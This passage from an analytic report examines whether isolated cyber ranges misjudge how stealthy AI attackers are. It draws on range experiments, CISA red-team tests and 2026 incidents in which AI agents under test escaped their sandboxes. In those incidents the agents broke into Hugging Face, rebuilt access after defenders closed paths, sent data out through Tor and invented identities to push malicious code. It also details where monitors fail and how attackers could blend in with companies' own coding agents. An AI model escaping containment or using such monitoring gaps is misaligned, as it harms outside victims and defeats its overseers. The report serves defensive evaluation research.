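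That conclusion makes sense if the aim is to predict how defenders would cope with a skilled human group. If the aim is to measure the model, the noise may be an accurate result, since a model that ignores instructions to be quiet in a range might also ignore them in a company. But *Synthetic APTs* also told the attacker that it was in a simulation and asked it to "complete the range", and a model that expects to be judged on captured machines has little reason to be careful.

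The military range's 4,157 alerts work out at 130 a minute. The SOC that Yang and colleagues studied received between 17 and 93 alerts a minute on average, so an attack like this would have more than doubled its alert rate. Different products count alerts differently, and analysts may have muted the relevant rule, but only an unusually noisy network would hide a burst of this size.

The location of the burst also matters, because the attacker was scanning internet-facing mail servers. In a company, strangers scan such servers and guess passwords on them all day, and analysts learn to ignore most of these attempts. An isolated range has no such traffic. Disconnecting a range from the internet therefore removes this background activity as well as access to the vendor's cloud, so a defender in the range has more reason to take a scan seriously.

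### Nobody to open the email

The lack of users also changes how the attacker behaves. In one run that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe, the attacker sent 21 phishing emails that would have attacked the webmail program of anyone who opened them, but nobody did. The APT29 imitation in *Synthetic APTs* tried the same approach and also got no response.

In a company, a successful phishing email might give the attacker a valid account without any failed logins. Phishing could not work in these ranges because they had no users, which left methods that are easier to detect, such as password guessing. A range without users can therefore understate stealth even if its defenders are no better than a company's. The earlier arithmetic omits this effect because it is based on the attacker taking the same steps in both settings.

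A defender can also respond more drastically in a range where nobody is trying to work. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran further tests on MHBench, an open-source range platform where the attacker collects "flags" that prove it has reached particular machines. On a network of 30 machines, the attacker found 20 of the 30 flags when there was no defence and none when a defender controlled every machine. The defenders had applied firewall rules that made every server unreachable, which in a company would have stopped the business as well as the attack. The fourth CAGE challenge deducted points for such interruptions, but the MHBench score counted only flags.

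Real employees could also help the defenders. Someone whose password suddenly stops working may call the IT department, and that call could be the first sign of an intrusion. Neither experiment seems to have included simulated staff, so the defenders had no such reports. This would make the attackers look stealthier than they would be in a company, though probably only when they disrupt people's work.

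### Little for the cloud to judge

Isolation should make newly written tools look stealthier, but *Synthetic APTs* found no custom malware in any of its 20 runs. Its text also says that encrypted control channels, the hidden connections an attacker uses to send commands, never appeared, but an appendix marks one for the APT29 imitation.

A reputation service would therefore have had little to check. In a few runs, the attacker installed modules on servers to capture passwords as people logged in, and a connected endpoint product might have checked those files. The paper doesn't treat the modules as custom malware or explain whether they were new programs or small changes to existing ones. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues saw their attacker write several Python scripts during the military runs, but the scripts seem to have run on the attacker's own machine, where the company's endpoint software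 could not have examined them.

The attackers wrote no malware, probably because they had easier options. In the undefended enterprise run, the attacker relied entirely on default or reused passwords and legitimate administration tools, and exploited no software flaws. Zero Energy had no planted route, and there the Astra models built their own tools.

A range's difficulty can therefore determine whether the missing cloud services matter. If default passwords give an attacker an easy route, it may never write a program that a reputation service could catch. Isolation then has almost no effect on the result, but it could still matter on a harder range. These 20 runs neither support nor weaken the prediction that isolation makes new tools look stealthier.

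### The takeover of the defenders' own tool

In eight of the ten enterprise runs in *Synthetic APTs*, the attacker took control of Velociraptor, the defender's tool for managing the other computers. The paper reports all ten in one passage, but eight more often. The attackers got in with passwords that the defender had not changed, and could then run commands on the monitored machines with the highest level of access.

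No group's profile had suggested using the tool. The attackers apparently found it and identified what it could do. The Lazarus imitation used it to take control of the whole domain within 84 minutes, and the Opus defender did not detect the takeover.

A vendor's cloud would probably not have helped, because Velociraptor was a legitimate tool that the defenders already used. The commands also travelled over the tool's usual connection, so they looked like ordinary administration to network monitoring.

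The quiet network should have made the takeover easier to spot. The defender was the tool's only legitimate user, so any command it had not issued was suspicious. Yet none of the listed detection triggers clearly refers to the takeover. Where the paper gives details, the defender had noticed something else, such as a scan or repeated failed logins.

A quiet range can understate an attacker's stealth only to the extent that its defenders detect attacks. If the AI defenders in the range caught almost none of these takeovers, defenders in a company could not do much worse, so the range's estimate would be nearly right. A more careful defender that compared the commands with its own records might catch most of the takeovers in the range but far fewer in a company, and the range would then understate stealth by a large margin. Improving the defender in a quiet range could therefore make its results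 less representative of a company.

The frequency of the takeovers is harder to apply to companies because it depended on default passwords that the range's designers had left on security tools. When the defender changed those passwords, the attacker could no longer get in that way.

The attackers also used the monitoring data. The APT41 imitation searched more than 48,000 stored alerts for usernames. In Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' enterprise run with an Opus defender, the attacker found the defender's commands in the logs. One contained the new password for an administrator account, which let the attacker take over the domain after all.

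The range generated many alerts, 48,000 of which are in an archive. The SOC that Yang and colleagues studied would have received that many within two days. But *Synthetic APTs* doesn't break the alerts down by source. The ranges already contained traces of earlier simulated intrusions, the defender's changes probably set off some alerts, and the attacker's password guesses set off more. Few of the alerts can have come from ordinary office work.

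An alert hides an attacker only if it draws analysts' attention elsewhere. If most of the 48,000 alerts came from the attacker, they made the attacker easier to find. The traces of earlier intrusions are closer to real background activity, since a defender could waste time on them. Several defenders found and removed old malware, though the papers don't show whether this delayed their response to the new attacker.

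### Scores for evasion

A range test measures stealth together with many other skills. Irregular also tests evasion separately, and on that test GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's lead over Sol was much larger on harder tests. It solved 86 of 226 challenges that involve real software and hardware with no planted flaws, while Sol solved 34. In long simulated operations, Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with Sol's 27%.

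Irregular describes the evasion tasks only as "well-scoped". It doesn't define success, name the detectors, or say whether they could reach a vendor's cloud or had to distinguish attacks from background activity. The scores could therefore overstate or understate the attackers' stealth.

Astra solved 20 of the 22 short tasks at least once. It had perfect scores in the two categories other than evasion, so both tasks it never solved must have been evasion tasks. The 52% may therefore combine some tasks the model usually solves with others it cannot yet solve at all. With so few tasks, the one-point difference between the models means very little. But evasion had the most room for improvement, and a large gain should still have been visible.

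Other evaluators have the data to measure detection but don't score it. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) presents an index that ranks AI models partly by how far they get in an attack on a monitored network. The company uses network traffic, security logs and intrusion sensors to check each model's progress, but it gives no credit for avoiding detection. An October update from Booz Allen (2026) added 12 models and kept the index's two component scores. The company could presumably count the alerts in each run from its existing records.

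Booz Allen also found that safeguards can interfere with tests of stealth. OpenAI's general model refused its request for a stealthy attack, while a version tuned for cybersecurity carried out the same task. To measure how stealthy a model can be, evaluators may need special access to a version that won't refuse.

### Measuring the biases directly

Neither *Synthetic APTs* nor *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* varied the amount of background activity or compared connected endpoint software with the same software offline, so their results on AI attackers in quiet, isolated ranges can't show how much detection would change in a busy or connected one.

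The same set-up could measure both biases. Researchers could build four versions of one range, making it either quiet or busy, with or without reputation signals. They would then run the same attacker and the same AI defender many times in each. The range would need to have no easy default passwords, or the attacker might never write a new tool. The simulated staff would need to open some of their email, and the defender, like a human team, would need a limit on how many alerts it could read.

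The number of runs needed depends on the size of the biases. If the defender notices 90% of attackers in the quiet version and 30% in the busy one, about ten runs of each would usually be enough to show the difference. If the figures are 90% and 70%, researchers would need about 60 runs of each. At five and a half hours per run, that is about 330 hours of attacks for each version. Staffing this with human analysts would be hard, but using AI defenders is feasible.

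## Tests on working networks

In a test on a real organisation's network, the security products are usually connected to their vendors, the employees are at work, and the analysts have other alerts to read. But someone has to know about the test to keep it safe, and defenders may behave differently if they have been warned.

### AISI's own cloud platform

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which AISI had several AI models attack a staging copy of its own research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud. The copy was a separate version of the platform with no real users or data. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to gain further permissions, read other researchers' data or steal credentials.

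One model found a five-step route to other users' data, using less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the route, but thought a routine review would have been unlikely to find it.

The staging copy had the same detection systems as the production platform. A basic commercial alerting system flagged nothing that the autonomous agents did. The more advanced one scanned the cloud environment and ran a small sensor on the machines. It detected unexpected traffic from the staging environment and repeated attempts to assume credentials, which means taking on the permissions of another account or service.

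AISI doesn't report how many alerts the advanced system raised, whether any concerned the five-step attack, or whether an analyst read them. The exercise is therefore evidence about *l* and *g*, the chances that software raises an alert, but not about *r*, the chance that somebody acts on it.

Staging had production's detection but not its users, so the exercise removes the bias caused by missing detection but keeps the one caused by missing user activity. The basic system would probably have failed in production too, because it missed the agents when little else was happening, and a few hundred busy researchers would only have added harmless activity that it could confuse with an attack. The exception would be a product that learns what is normal and had too little activity in staging to learn from.

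The advanced system's success may not carry over as well. Unexpected traffic is easy to recognise in an environment with little traffic. On the production platform, where researchers start new experiments and move data around, the same traffic might look ordinary. A fixed rule about repeated attempts to assume credentials would still raise an alert there. But automated jobs on a cloud platform take on other permissions all day, and a misconfigured job can fail repeatedly, so an analyst would have to tell the agent from the broken job.

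The exercise also reveals little about reputation signals, because agents that start with a valid account may never run an unfamiliar program.

### One red team, two organisations

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has a red team, a group that attacks organisations at their request. According to CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024), the team imitates real attackers to assess how well an organisation detects and responds to them.

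On 25 August 2026, CISA published advisory AA26-237A, "A Tale of Two SOCs", about two tests it had run at the same time with similar methods, one on Organisation A, which works in government services, and the other on Organisation B, a water utility.

The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that the red team attacking Organisation A found a web application with default passwords, used it to send phishing emails from an internal address, and gained access to four workstations. The team took over the domain by exploiting insecure settings, then reached three sensitive business systems using passwords and keys it found in readable files.

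The endpoint software at Organisation A raised low- or medium-severity alerts about this, but the SOC did not respond to them. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) explains that the red team could tell because it was reading the SOC's email. The team also took screenshots and recorded keystrokes on the analysts' workstations, according to ComplianceHub (2026).

Thousands of false alarms from normal business activity had hidden the real alerts. Press accounts give neither an exact number nor a period, so the load is hard to judge. A few thousand over several weeks would be light compared with the daily load at the SOC that Yang and colleagues studied. But many of the false alarms at Organisation A had a higher severity than the real alerts, so an analyst who started with the most severe ones would have reached the red team's alerts last. Uetz and colleagues' finding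 that severity alone ranks alerts poorly seems to apply here.

Analysts looked at one real alert, about a server that manages software on the organisation's computers. They discussed it in chat, couldn't work out who owned the server or what it was for, and closed the alert as a false positive. The AI defenders in *Synthetic APTs* would have been less likely to make this mistake, because their instructions listed the important machines.

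At Organisation B, three employees clicked a malicious link in a phishing email. Each time, the endpoint software raised a medium-severity alert about a program that had loaded an unexpected code library. The SOC isolated the three workstations in 2, 10 and 20 minutes. Nobody has published whether a local rule or the vendor's cloud raised these alerts, so the case doesn't show how much the cloud helped.

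CISA then changed the test. "Trusted agents", the few utility staff who knew about it, ran the red team's program on a chosen computer to give the team the access it would have had if nobody had noticed the phishing. From there, the team took over the domain and reached business systems and cloud accounts.

It is therefore true that CISA "compromised both organisations", but this reveals little about stealth. Zero Energy's solve rate has the same weakness. Evaluators could address it by copying CISA's restart in a range with defenders. They would record when the defender removed the AI attacker, then put the attacker back to see how far it could have gone. A single run would then give both a detection time and a measure of capability.

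### What Organisation B noticed later

After the restart, the red team found a service account's password in a readable file and used the account to gain control of the domain. ComplianceHub mentions no response from the SOC at this stage. The next detection it describes came when the team reached a gateway computer at the edge of the network that controls the utility's physical equipment. The SOC quarantined that computer.

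This fits the prediction that production defenders catch unfamiliar programs more easily than valid accounts. The SOC isolated a workstation within two minutes but seems to have missed the takeover of its whole domain. By then, however, the trusted agents had arranged the team's access, and it isn't clear what the analysts knew about the test or whether they were free to stop it.

The gateway had no outbound internet access, so the red team could not set up a connection to control it. Endpoint software on such a computer may also be unable to reach its vendor's cloud, unless the company provides an internal relay. An isolated range could be a fair model of this part of a production network.

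Organisation B also detected some activity in the cloud. When the team logged in to Microsoft's Azure portal with a stolen account, an automated alert fired and staff blocked the account. The utility had set up alerts for logins with "unfamiliar sign-in properties" and for suspicious requests to Microsoft's services. Some of these were triggered by the name that a public hacking tool sends with each request, and others by accounts that made too many requests.

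These alerts complicate the earlier estimate that a vendor can add almost nothing against a valid account, because a cloud identity service can compare a login with the account's past behaviour. But one blocked login doesn't show that *g* exceeds 0.5, the point at which the worked example's result for valid accounts would reverse. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) also reports that the alerts about the hacking tool and the unusual requests came after the team had gained access to the cloud. The team could eventually read every employee's email.

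### What two organisations can show

The two tests show how much *r* can vary. In the worked example, a range overstates the stealth of a new tool when the production SOC handles about 14% or more of its alerts in time. Organisation B acted on all three alerts about the phishing programs. If the alerts were independent, a SOC that handled 37% of such alerts would act on all three only about 5% of the time, so Organisation B's true rate was probably well above 14%. The alerts weren't fully independent, though, because finding one infected workstation is a good reason to look for others. Organisation A acted on none of its alerts, so its rate was probably below 14%.

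With the worked example's other numbers, an isolated range with an attentive SOC would overstate a new tool's stealth at Organisation B and understate it at Organisation A. So the direction of the bias for new tools can depend on the company, even if its endpoint software works well. For valid accounts, the range would greatly understate the attacker's chances at Organisation A and might be roughly right for a SOC as attentive as Organisation B's.

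Organisation A's structure and procedures also contributed to the difference between the two organisations, so background activity does not explain all of it. Organisation A had several SOCs with different endpoint products, and none could see what the others saw. Its analysts had no escalation procedures and little authority to act. Geller (2026), in *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results*, names operational silos and technological sprawl among the main problems. The analysts also dismissed an alert without knowing who owned the server involved, and less background activity would not have given them that information.

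WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), written for water utilities, credits Organisation B's success to knowing what normal activity looked like and letting defenders act quickly, rather than to a bigger budget. CISA similarly recommends that organisations filter out alerts about normal business, which suggests that background activity hides attackers much less when a SOC has tuned its rules.

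The attacks also differed in that the phishing emails at Organisation A came from an internal address, which employees are more likely to trust. This probably matters less than it seems, because the alerts at both organisations were about what happened on the computers afterwards.

Tests of two organisations can show that both outcomes happen, but not how often. Both organisations had volunteered, and CISA seldom publishes the results of such tests. Organisations that volunteer may care more about security than most, and CISA may prefer to publish cases with a clear lesson. These two effects would bias the sample in different ways, and nobody outside CISA can tell by how much.

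CISA (2023) describes an earlier case in which an organisation did worse than Organisation A. The organisation had mature security but never detected the red team on its production network, even when the team tried to provoke a response. This gives some support to the prediction that ranges understate the stealth of noisy attackers, though it is only one case.

This evidence settles little about slow attacks. CISA's SILENTSHIELD assessments are better suited to studying them. Without giving notice, CISA imitates a state's hackers over a long period to measure how long they could stay in the network. Its red team then works with the defenders on what went undetected. Judging how well an AI agent hides over months would require a test of similar length.

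### From human to AI attackers

CISA's attackers were people, but much of what it learned about defenders should apply to AI attackers too. A high-severity false alarm draws attention away from a real alert, whether a person or an AI triggered the real one. An analyst who lacks the authority to isolate a computer will be slow to respond to either.

The attackers' choices carry over less well. CISA's team altered a known tool for mapping accounts so that endpoint software would be less likely to recognise it, and it checked the SOC's email for signs of detection. The AI attackers in *Synthetic APTs* gave themselves away mostly by scanning and failed logins. At Organisation A, an AI agent behaving this way would probably have set off more alerts than CISA's team did, and perhaps more severe ones. Staff might still not have responded, since the organisation in CISA's 2023 advisory failed to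 detect even deliberate attempts to provoke a response.

An AI attacker might also move faster. Organisation B took up to 20 minutes to isolate a workstation. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest solve of Zero Energy took more than five hours, and the fastest domain takeover through the defender's own tool in *Synthetic APTs* took 84 minutes. At those speeds, Organisation B would have removed the attacker long before it reached its goal. A faster model, or a network with an easier route, would give defenders less time to respond.

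Real employees at both organisations fell for phishing emails, whereas nobody opened the ones that AI attackers sent in isolated ranges. But at Organisation B the phishing caused the alerts, because each victim's computer ran an unfamiliar program. Phishing for a password might have triggered fewer alerts.

### ARTEMIS on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on a large university's computer science network, which had real users and about 8,000 machines. Ten professional testers and several AI agents looked for weaknesses, each with a student's level of access.

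The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, uses one AI model to supervise others that work on separate targets. The better of its two versions found nine valid vulnerabilities and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Its models date from 2025, so the result greatly understates what current models can do.

The study reports no detection results. It scores each finding partly on "detection complexity", which means how hard the weakness is to find, not how hard the attacker is to notice. Lin and colleagues leave the connection to defensive tools such as a SIEM for future work.

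The university's IT staff knew about the test. One of them watched the network's logs for problems, and staff approved flagged actions that the defences would otherwise have blocked. The defences therefore detected some of the activity, but the paper doesn't report how many actions were flagged or which participants took them.

Because the staff knew about the test, its results could mislead a reader in two ways. The staff let flagged actions continue, so some of the attackers' findings may have depended on steps that would normally have failed. Treating those findings as evidence of stealth would overrate the attackers. But staff watching for an attack should notice more than they would on an ordinary day, so a simple count of what they noticed would underrate the attackers.

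A count of the approvals would still be valuable. The agents used the same type of starting machine as the professionals and attacked the same network, so the two groups' flagged actions per hour could be compared directly to see which was noisier. Software could count the flags, so the result wouldn't depend on what the staff noticed. At present, the main evidence on noise is a comparison of ARTEMIS with one of the best professionals. The professional began with medium-intensity scans of every network in the test. ARTEMIS started with lighter scans and then concentrated on interesting machines, so its opening was, if anything, a little quieter.

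ARTEMIS ran almost three sub-agents at once on average, and up to eight, while the human professionals had to follow leads more or less one at a time. More parallel work probably means more alerts per hour, although it could also shorten the attack. The professionals were told to avoid damage but weren't told to avoid detection, so the study doesn't show how well they could have avoided it.

The network also differed from a typical company's. Most machines ran Unix-based systems, and only a few ran Windows. The university required endpoint detection and central logging only on moderate- and high-risk systems, so an attacker on a low-risk machine might have faced neither.

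### An AI agent at a security company

In 2026 the security company Sophos ran an AI agent against its own environment. Claw Times reports that the agent produced 23 useful findings and set off many alerts across Sophos's monitoring systems. Sophos had chosen speed and coverage over stealth, and its team noted that a covert test would need a different design. People also had to approve some of the agent's actions.

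This suggests that connected, commercial monitoring can detect a noisy AI agent on a real network. Claw Times doesn't report whether the SOC expected the agent or how quickly anyone responded. No one seems to have published a test of an AI agent against a SOC that had no warning.

### Comparing the designs

A test can measure both biases only if the vendor's cloud services are on, the background activity is real, and someone reads the alerts and is free to act on them. The table compares the main test designs on these conditions. "Probably" means that the published accounts don't confirm a connection to the vendor, but the organisation runs commercial security products in a working network, where such a connection is normal.

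| Test | Attacker | Cloud detection on? | Real background activity? | Did anyone read the alerts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | AI | Apparently not | No | No |
| *Synthetic APTs* | AI | No | No | Yes, an AI defender |
| AISI's cloud platform | AI | Yes, as in production | No | Not reported |
| ARTEMIS | AI | Probably, on some machines | Yes | Yes, but staff let flagged actions continue |
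| Sophos | AI | Probably | Probably | Not reported |
| CISA, Organisation A | Human | Probably | Yes | A few, but nobody acted |
| CISA, Organisation B | Human | Probably | Yes | Yes, and they acted within minutes |

Only CISA's tests come close to meeting all the conditions, and their attackers were human. The tests also cannot separate the two biases, because CISA did not repeat an attack with the vendor's cloud switched off or with the employees away.

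AISI's staging copy could safely fill part of the gap if AISI sent the staging alerts, without marking their source, to the analysts who handle production alerts. The agents would never touch real users or data, but analysts would have to divide their attention between the agents' alerts and real ones. This would correct *r* but leave some bias in *l*, because detectors that learn from past activity would still be learning from an unusually quiet environment.

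It also seems possible to run a full test of an AI agent on a production network without warning the SOC. In the university study, a researcher watched each agent at all times and could kill its process, shut down its machine or cut its network connection without help from the defenders. CISA's use of trusted agents shows how a few people inside an organisation can know about a test while the analysts do not. The trusted agents would have to step in if the analysts were about to shut down an important service, and the researchers could record that moment as the end of the attack.

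## How real AI-run intrusions were noticed

AI agents have already attacked organisations that had no warning of a test. Spies directed some of these agents. Other agents attacked outside systems on their own initiative while a developer or evaluator was testing them. An isolated range could reproduce only some of the signals that exposed the agents.

### A spying campaign that the model's developer noticed

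In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it calls GTG-1002, and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, had used the coding agent Claude Code against about 30 organisations. According to Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), people set the objectives, but AI agents did 80% to 90% of the work.

Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025. Unlike the targets, it could see the group's requests to Claude. The group had divided the attack into small tasks that each looked like ordinary security work, and Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* argues that only the sequence of tasks revealed an intrusion. Irregular also says the commands and scans looked to the targets like the work of a busy engineer. Irregular was commenting on Anthropic's report, so its account is weak evidence about what the targets' own SOCs saw.

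The group relied on familiar open-source hacking tools instead of exotic malware. Endpoint software can often recognise such tools without the cloud, so isolation would probably have weakened a defender's detection only slightly in this case. The absence of engineers doing their normal work in a range would matter more.

No range reproduces the signal that exposed this campaign, because its defenders cannot see the model developer's records. A range may therefore overstate the stealth of an attacker who rents a model from a company that monitors its customers, provided the company warns the victims in time. The missing signal makes no difference for an attacker who runs a downloaded model on private computers, because the developer has no records of that use.

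### Two and a half days inside Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which AI agents write working attacks on vulnerable software. The agents escaped their isolated test environment. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the solutions, and broke into its production systems to look for them.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits its AI triage, which uses language models to separate real signals from daily noise. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the summary of Hugging Face's later account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI dates the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's servers to 04:38 UTC on Saturday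 11 July. The last action Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 on Monday, about 58 hours later.

The software raised an alert before the staff reacted. According to Anzenna, a security vendor that quotes Hugging Face's timeline, signals came from the SIEM, live monitoring of running programs and other layers. Each was ambiguous alone, but the AI triage combined them into a coherent sign of attack. However, the system did not raise the alert's severity, so it never paged the person on call. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

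An isolated range could include the same sensors and AI triage, since nothing in these accounts suggests that a vendor's reputation service contributed to the detection. It would be less likely to reproduce the delay. This intruder spread through several of Hugging Face's internal clusters over a weekend, whereas a range's defenders would probably be on duty from the start. A range with an attentive defender would probably have made this agent look easier to stop than it was.

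Background activity also made the agent harder to notice. It used valid credentials that Hugging Face's customers had accidentally exposed on the internet, and it exchanged commands and results with the compromised servers through datasets on Hugging Face's site. People upload datasets there all day, which would not happen in a range without users.

The number of actions looks less conspicuous next to a large SOC's normal workload. The agent averaged about 3,900 recorded actions a day. If every action had raised an alert, those alerts would have made up 3% to 16% of the total at the SOC that Yang and colleagues studied. Hugging Face's sensors could have recorded only some of the actions, because the agent also worked on other companies' systems.

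Defenders did not remove the agent as soon as they noticed it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the agent rebuilt its access whenever they closed one path. When Hugging Face staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack logs, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, and the company had to switch to an open-weight model on its own computers. AI defenders in a range may not face such refusals if evaluators have arranged special access, in which case the range would make the defence look stronger than it would be in a real intrusion.

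### OpenAI's earlier alerts

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Its technical report describes four occasions when staff noticed something:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent use an improvised message board and reach the internet against the rules.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scans to an ExploitGym test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
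- On 5 July, responders investigated the failure of an internal store of software packages. They found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI replaced the store, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July.
- On 19 July, an alert reported unusual requests involving the accounts that manage the package store. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of them.

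The agents had regained internet access on 8 July, so they had been online for 11 days when the last of these alerts came. Hugging Face had already announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

The June alert came from a local rule that detected the scanning. Somebody read the alert and correctly identified its source, but the response failed because the source was a hacking test, which seemed to explain the activity. A defender in a range who knows that an attacker is coming has no such innocent explanation.

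OpenAI now has software that reads its models' written reasoning, and calculates that this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A victim cannot read an attacker's reasoning, so evaluators measuring stealth should not count an alarm from such software as detection by the defender.

### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The British institute was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs, and had deliberately given the agents internet access. On the morning of 28 July 2026, its security team received an alert about data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff then found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a public software project. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped every run and isolated the machines involved.

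AISI found the rest in its own records. Software and human experts reviewed all the runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The first action happened on 25 July, so the agents had acted against outsiders for up to three days before the alert. AISI notes that the alert came from general security monitoring, not from anything built to watch the test.

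A potential victim also noticed. The agent invented several identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer refused. Another member of the public suspected the code was malicious and opened it only in a secure environment. AISI thought the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people's vigilance.

An isolated range would have produced neither signal. No data can leave it through Tor, and it contains nobody who might distrust a stranger's code. Without such people, this kind of attacker looks stealthier.

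### Who noticed

The table separates detection by a target from detection by a developer or evaluator.

| Case | Who noticed | Signal | Delay | Possible in an isolated range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 campaign | Anthropic, the model's developer | Apparently the pattern of requests to Claude | Not reported | No |
| Hugging Face | The target | Several weak signals that AI triage combined | Up to about 58 hours after the first confirmed leak | Yes |
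| OpenAI's research network | The developer, also a target | Scanning, a system failure and unusual account activity | One day from the June takeover of the package store to the scanning alert | Yes |
| AISI's test | The evaluator | Data leaving through Tor | Up to three days | No |
| Software project in AISI's test | The target | A maintainer's suspicion | Not reported | No, unless it includes people |

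Other escapes became known mainly through the developer. OpenAI found in its investigation that its agents had also used an account at an unnamed storage company and broken into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions a separate case in which OpenAI paused an unreleased model after it escaped a test environment and posted to GitHub, the code-sharing site.

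Judging stealth from the 2026 escapes by models from Anthropic, Google and Meta requires knowing when each affected company's own staff or software first flagged the intrusion, and whether that was before the developer contacted the company.

### Did anyone flag the new tools?

The public cases give little evidence that production defences flag tools newly written by AI. At Hugging Face, an agent wrote a program to control the compromised servers, and the agents eventually ran code on 41 of them. No automatic block prevented this, and the company credits the discovery to a combination of signals rather than to any file being new.

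This doesn't refute the claim either, because the compromised machines were cloud servers that process datasets, while the evidence for reputation checks comes mainly from Windows programs on ordinary computers. An office computer with a strict policy on unknown programs might have stopped a similar tool at once.

Malware that uses AI while it runs raises a further difficulty. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe LAMEHUG, which gets commands from a language model during the attack. Ukraine's computer emergency team documented it in June 2025 after Russian state-sponsored attackers used it. A reputation service can judge the original program, but the commands that the model generates may never be saved as files. LAMEHUG's discovery doesn't show that a reputation service detected it.

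LAMEHUG also needs a connection to its language model, so it could not work in a fully isolated range. In a company, defenders might notice the malware through that connection, though this is less likely where many employees use language models every day.

Even a correct alert could be useless if the attacker finishes before anyone responds. In *AI agent at the wheel*, Clark describes an intrusion observed by researchers at the security company Sysdig, in which an attacker's AI agent exploited a flaw in an online programming notebook and copied an internal database within an hour. Organisation B in CISA's tests isolated computers in 20 minutes or less, which might have been fast enough to protect the database, but a SOC that left its alerts until Monday would have been too late.

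Elastic, which sells detection software, says its existing rules cover the kinds of behaviour seen at Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agent stole credentials and moved between systems much as human attackers do. But Elastic matched its rules to the attack after Hugging Face had published the details. A matching rule doesn't show that an alert would have stood out on a busy day, and Hugging Face's experience suggests that raising an alert was easier than getting it noticed.

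### Alerts from companies' own AI agents

Companies' own AI agents now set off false alarms too. In *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, Fishbein (2026) reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from Intezer customers. About 73,000, or 0.43%, involved AI tools. Fishbein reports a 685% increase between February and June 2026, to nearly eight times the February figure.

Intezer has a commercial interest in this finding, because it sells AI software that sorts alerts. The 685% increase is also hard to interpret, because Fishbein applies the figure first to the share of alerts that involve AI and later to their number. If it refers to the number, some of the growth may have come from customers Intezer gained during the study. The article also mentions an 18-fold rise over six months, but reporting was stable across regions only from February to June.

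Fishbein classed 94.1% of the AI-related alerts as noise and 5.8% as real risks, such as a coding agent running with its permission checks switched off. About 15 alerts, or 0.02%, came from real attacks. The attacks Fishbein confirmed were phishing emails that used AI companies' names as bait, and none came from a customer's own agent.

Many of the false alarms come from detection rules written before coding agents existed. The genuine installer for Anthropic's desktop program set off a ransomware alert at several companies. For the rules that coding agents triggered most, 77% to 99% of alerts came from harmless activity. In one case, a coding tool used a known method of extracting passwords from a computer's memory, probably while trying to fix a bug.

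Harmless activity by coding agents causes only 0.43% of all alerts, so it adds little to an analyst's total workload. It could still hide an AI attacker unusually well, because these false alarms are concentrated in the rules that such an attacker is likely to trigger. Coding agents write scripts, run commands in quick succession, open network connections and read stored passwords. For example, if a rule about password access raises ten alerts a month, one of them from an attacker, and the company's coding agents add 90 harmless alerts, the share of true alerts falls from 10% to 1%.

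An analyst who saw strange commands on an employee's computer could once ask the employee about them, and a denial suggested an intruder. Now the employee's coding agent may have run the commands without the employee noticing. Fishbein explains that the analyst must first work out whether an AI tool was responsible.

Automatic triage could increase the effect. In Intezer's data, software closed 81.7% of AI-related alerts without showing them to an analyst, and only 5.4% went to a person as urgent. If an attacker's alerts had at most that 5.4% chance of reaching a person, and nobody read the rest in time, the other numbers from the earlier worked example would give about a 0.01 chance of detecting an attacker's use of a valid account in production, compared with 0.18 in the range. Even for a new tool, the chance would be about 0.03, compared with 0.09, unless software blocked the tool automatically.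 This calculation is pessimistic because good triage should pass on real attacks much more often than harmless activity.

Nobody seems to have measured how well an AI attacker hides among a company's own agents. Mittelsteadt and colleagues forecast that attackers' agents will blend in with legitimate ones. The closest real example is OpenAI's response to the June scanning, in which responders traced the activity to the company's own test and then let it continue.

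A coding agent normally works on a developer's computer under that developer's account, so an attacker behaving like one on a payroll server should still look odd. Fishbein recommends running coding agents inside containers or virtual machines, which would make their activity easier to tell apart from other activity.

Evaluators could reproduce some of this background by giving the simulated developers in a range real coding agents and real programming work. If the range is isolated, the models behind those agents would also have to run inside it.

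### Intrusions missing from the record

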